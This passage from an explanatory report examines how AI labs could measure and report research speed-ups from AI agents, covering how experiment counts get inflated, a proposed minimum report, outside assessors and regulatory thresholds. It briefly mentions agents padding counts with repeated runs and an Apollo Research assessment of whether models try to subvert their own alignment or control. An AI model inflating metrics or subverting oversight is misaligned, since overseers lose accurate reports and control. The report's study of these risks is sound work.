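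| True correlation | Observations needed | Months with one team | Months with ten overlapping teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 29 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 85 | 24 |

A six-month delay between experiments and measured gains would add six months to each figure, and noise would lengthen them further. If half of the variation in measured efficiency gains were error, a true correlation of 0.5 would look like 0.35, and the lab would need about 61 observations instead of 29.

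A lab with ten teams might therefore need one to three years, during which its agents would change a lot. A relationship that held in the first year, when people chose most of the experiments, might not hold in the second.

Even then, the lab would have tested only whether throughput predicts progress. To test Prentice's fourth condition, it would also have to vary the treatment, for example by giving a stronger agent to randomly chosen teams three months before the rest. If those teams made more progress than others that ran as many experiments with the same computing power, the agents would be helping in ways that the experiment count doesn't measure. Randomised trials of work with and without AI can make a similar comparison for individual tasks, but they usually end long before anyone could see an effect on a finished model.

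## How reported figures can be distorted and what a usable report would contain

Once a lab starts publishing experiment counts and cycle times, people have a reason to improve the figures as well as the research. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law a more general wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

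Researchers mostly run experiments because they want the answers, but if managers award promotions or chips for a high experiment count, researchers also have a reason to run experiments whose answers they don't need. A target for idea-to-result time similarly rewards people who pick easy ideas.

Wells Fargo, an American bank, set sales targets for its branch staff and told investors that the average household held about six of its products. To meet the targets, employees opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank later estimated that customers may not have authorised up to 3.5 million accounts opened between 2009 and 2016. In 2020, the US securities regulator found that Wells Fargo had kept promoting the products-per-household figure to investors although unused, unneeded and unauthorised accounts had inflated it. Experiment counts could be inflated in the same way, because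 an AI agent can launch a pointless training run with even less effort than it takes to open an account.

Rewarding a count doesn't always make it misleading. In the 1990s, Australia based part of its university research funding on the number of publications. Linda Butler concluded in 2003 that academics had published more but that the impact of their work had declined relative to that of other countries. Peter van den Besselaar and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2017 with data covering a longer period and found that both output and quality had risen.

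### Deliberate inflation and drift

A lab can deliberately inflate a figure by changing what it counts. The figure's meaning can also drift unintentionally, for example when agents make small runs so easy that researchers launch more of them.

The table applies six kinds of distortion to the invented lab's first week, when 10 researchers completed 100 experiments. Each row changes one thing.

| Route | Example | What the lab reports |
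|---|---|---|
| Splitting sweeps | Two of the 100 experiments were sweeps of 50 runs, and the lab counts every run | 19.8 experiments per researcher instead of 10 |
| Favouring tiny runs | The lab replaces one large experiment with 60 small ones | 15.9 per researcher |
| Relaunching jobs | Agents repeat 30 small experiments that had already given clear answers | 13 per researcher |
| Redefining experimenters | Three people ran nothing, and the lab stops counting them | 14.3 per researcher |
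| Starting the clock late | An idea waits four weeks for someone to code it and takes six more weeks, and the lab counts only the six | A cycle time of 6 weeks instead of 10 |
| Lowering the standard | The lab accepts one successful test instead of two | 2.5 times as many validated results, in the earlier example of 200 candidate changes |

These effects multiply. If the lab split its sweeps and also stopped counting the three inactive people, it would report 28.3 experiments per researcher, almost three times the original figure, for the same research.

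Tiny runs and relaunched jobs could easily accumulate without anyone intending to distort the figures, since some agents repeat nearly identical runs when they get stuck. The other ways of distorting the figures usually require someone to choose a new rule, but not always. For example, if agents triple the number of results awaiting review, reviewers may check each one less carefully even though the written standard stays the same.

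Published definitions would let readers see when a definition changes, but not when the mix of work changes under the same definitions. Readers also need figures that show this mix, such as the number of experiments of each size.

A company can also mislead readers by publishing only its good months. Chan and colleagues expect companies to do this with benchmark results, because they have commercial reasons to share strong scores and may leave out weak ones. OpenAI does not seem to have done this with its experiment counts. It published new charts in November even though, by one commenter's reading, growth had nearly stopped.

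### Reasons to look slow

A company that expects regulation may prefer to look slow. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate how much of their research is done by AI because they fear government intervention. Most of the methods in the table can also make research look slower. A lab could count a batch of ten questions as one experiment, divide the number of experiments by its total headcount, and measure idea-to-result time from when someone first mentions an idea in passing.

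The same company might want to look fast to investors and slow to regulators. Small differences in wording matter most near a threshold, as with Anthropic's August statement that its speed-up was below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2, so the wording isn't evidence that it was trying to look slow.

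### A minimum report

A useful report could be short. Each of these six fields prevents a particular mistake:

- Experiments by size band, with the number of researchers and the number who ran an experiment. Size bands stop a flood of tiny tests from looking like growth in all kinds of research. With both headcounts, readers can calculate either ratio, so the lab gains nothing by redefining an experimenter.
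- Total computing power used for research, and the share that agents consumed. Without the total, readers may credit agents with growth that came from extra chips. Without the agents' share, they can't tell whether the extra chips went to experiments at all.
- The median and 90th-percentile queue wait, in each size band. A single median mostly describes small jobs, so it can fall while the experiments that settle important questions wait longer.
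- The standard for a validated result, and how many positive and negative results met it. This stops a lab from reporting more results simply because it has begun to accept weaker evidence.
- Cycle time by the month in which ideas began, with unfinished ideas included. Otherwise, recent ideas look fast because only the quick ones have finished.
- Definitions that stay the same, or earlier figures recalculated under the new ones. Otherwise a change of definition looks like a change in the research.

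Statisticians use the term "back-casting" for recalculating earlier figures under a new definition. When the US government began to count research spending as investment in 2013, it recalculated GDP back to 1929. A lab whose old records lack the necessary detail could instead publish figures under both the old and new definitions for a few months.

Regulators would also need the computing total to enforce any limit on research computing power. Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to growth in its research computing power and argues that this supports such limits.

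Here is the report for the invented lab's two weeks. An asterisk marks a number added for illustration. A result counts as validated if two researchers get the same answer using different seeds.

| Field | Before agents | After agents |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 10 | 10 |
| Researchers who ran an experiment | 7* | 9* |
| Experiments under 1,000 GPU-hours | 90 | 390 |
| Experiments of 1,000 GPU-hours or more | 10 | 5 |
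| GPU-hours used for research | 138,000 | 150,000* |
| Agents' share of those GPU-hours | 0%* | 8%* |
| Queue wait for small experiments, median and 90th percentile | 1 and 4 hours* | 2 and 10 hours* |
| Queue wait for large experiments, median and 90th percentile | 24 and 60 hours* | 72 and 170 hours* |
| Validated results | 1 positive, 3 negative* | 1 positive, 4 negative* |
| Ideas begun in the same month | 30* | 90* |
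| Share of those ideas validated within 4 weeks | 20%* | 10%* |
| Share validated within 12 weeks | 50%* | Not yet known |
| Definitions | Recalculated under the later rules | Current rules |

The number of experiments almost quadrupled, but validated results rose only from four to five, a difference that could easily be chance. The number of ideas validated within four weeks rose from six to nine, but their share of all ideas begun fell by half. Large experiments also waited three times as long. A reader might reasonably suspect that agents had filled the queue with new ideas and that the shortage of large runs was delaying results.

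A real report should cover a longer period. With only five large experiments in a week, the 90th-percentile wait is essentially the longest wait, and one unusual job could change it greatly. Quarterly reports would be less noisy and would still appear well before most of the models that the research contributes to.

### What the figures would reveal to competitors

The computing total is probably the hardest field to publish. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of computing power as highly sensitive because it shows how a company's resources compare with its rivals' and how productive its research is. They note that many leading companies stopped disclosing the computing power used for pretraining in 2024. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing and training information among the things the company can't share publicly.

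Size bands could reveal something similar, since a sudden group of very large experiments might show that a lab was preparing a bigger model. Rivals would learn from long queue waits that the lab was short of chips. The number of validated results and the cycle times seem safer to publish, provided the lab doesn't describe the ideas.

A lab could hide the size of its cluster by publishing its computing power as an index. If the invented lab set its first week at 100, the second week would be about 109. Readers would see the growth but not the number of chips. However, anyone who learned the true figure for one week could work out all the others.

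Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly in the form of industry-wide totals. Metrics reported this way could include the distribution of computing power and the share of research spending that goes to it. They suggest that independent organisations estimate metrics that can be worked out from public sources, such as researcher headcount.

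Industry totals protect secrets partly by hiding changes at individual labs, which may be what a regulator most wants to see. If three labs are the same size and one doubles its research computing power, the total rises by 33%, the same as if all three had grown by a third. Totals would also combine figures that the labs had defined differently. A government could avoid the first problem by receiving each lab's figures privately and publishing only the total, but it would still need common definitions.

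### What outside assessors can see and publish

The internal data that METR reviewed for its assessment of Anthropic would cover part of the minimum report, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing information. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted content.

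In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto the reports but can require narrow redactions. It also argues that evaluators should be independent, including by holding no shares in the company they assess.

OpenAI's programme is newer and has a different purpose. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

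Neither of the two assignments with published details is about research speed. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Checking experiment counts would probably need a separate agreement.

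Critics think the access is too limited even for the programme's own purposes. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would grant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

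An assessor with access to a lab's records could check much of the minimum report with fairly little work. The GPU-hours in all the size bands should add up to the total for experiments in the cluster's log. To check the experiment count, the assessor could draw 50 entries at random, read the code and notes behind each one, and decide whether it should have been counted. If all 50 were counted correctly, the true share of wrongly counted entries would probably be below 6%. If ten were counted wrongly, the share would probably be between 11% and 33%, enough to cast doubt on the published trend.

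Cycle times are harder to check. An assessor can confirm when a result passed review, but may not find any record of the first conversation about the idea.

### Legal requirements and thresholds

The main laws relevant to this kind of reporting don't require experiment counts or cycle times. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, as Chan and colleagues explain. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of computing power. A company could comply with both without revealing whether its research had sped up.

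OpenAI favours a stronger requirement. In September it wrote that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Such a rule would still have to specify which figures to report, or each company could choose its own.

A usable report would also have to specify what happens when the figures rise. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) reviewed the metrics that Anthropic and OpenAI had published, including OpenAI's data on experiments, and noted that neither company had proposed thresholds at which these metrics would trigger limits.

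Anthropic and OpenAI have other kinds of thresholds in their safety policies. Anthropic's applies if AI doubles the overall pace of progress. OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement applies if a model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Someone has to judge whether a company has reached either threshold, because a count of experiments isn't enough to determine this.

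A limit on the experiment count would be easy to apply but easy to evade. Suppose a regulator limited labs to 20 experiments per researcher per week. The invented lab, with 39.5, could comply by recording every two experiments as one, lowering its figure to 19.75 without changing its research.

AI researchers have raised a similar objection to limits in general. Bodkin and colleagues cite Field, Douglas and Krueger's survey of 25 researchers, in which respondents doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for automated AI research. One argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about.

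Bodkin and colleagues propose a different test for limiting research. Independent auditors would pick an important piece of work, such as a completed experiment and its conclusions, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would have to pause that work, and any release that depended on it, until they could. Changing how it counts experiments would not help a lab pass. But the audits test understanding rather than speed, so a lab whose staff could explain every result might still double its pace without triggering a limit.
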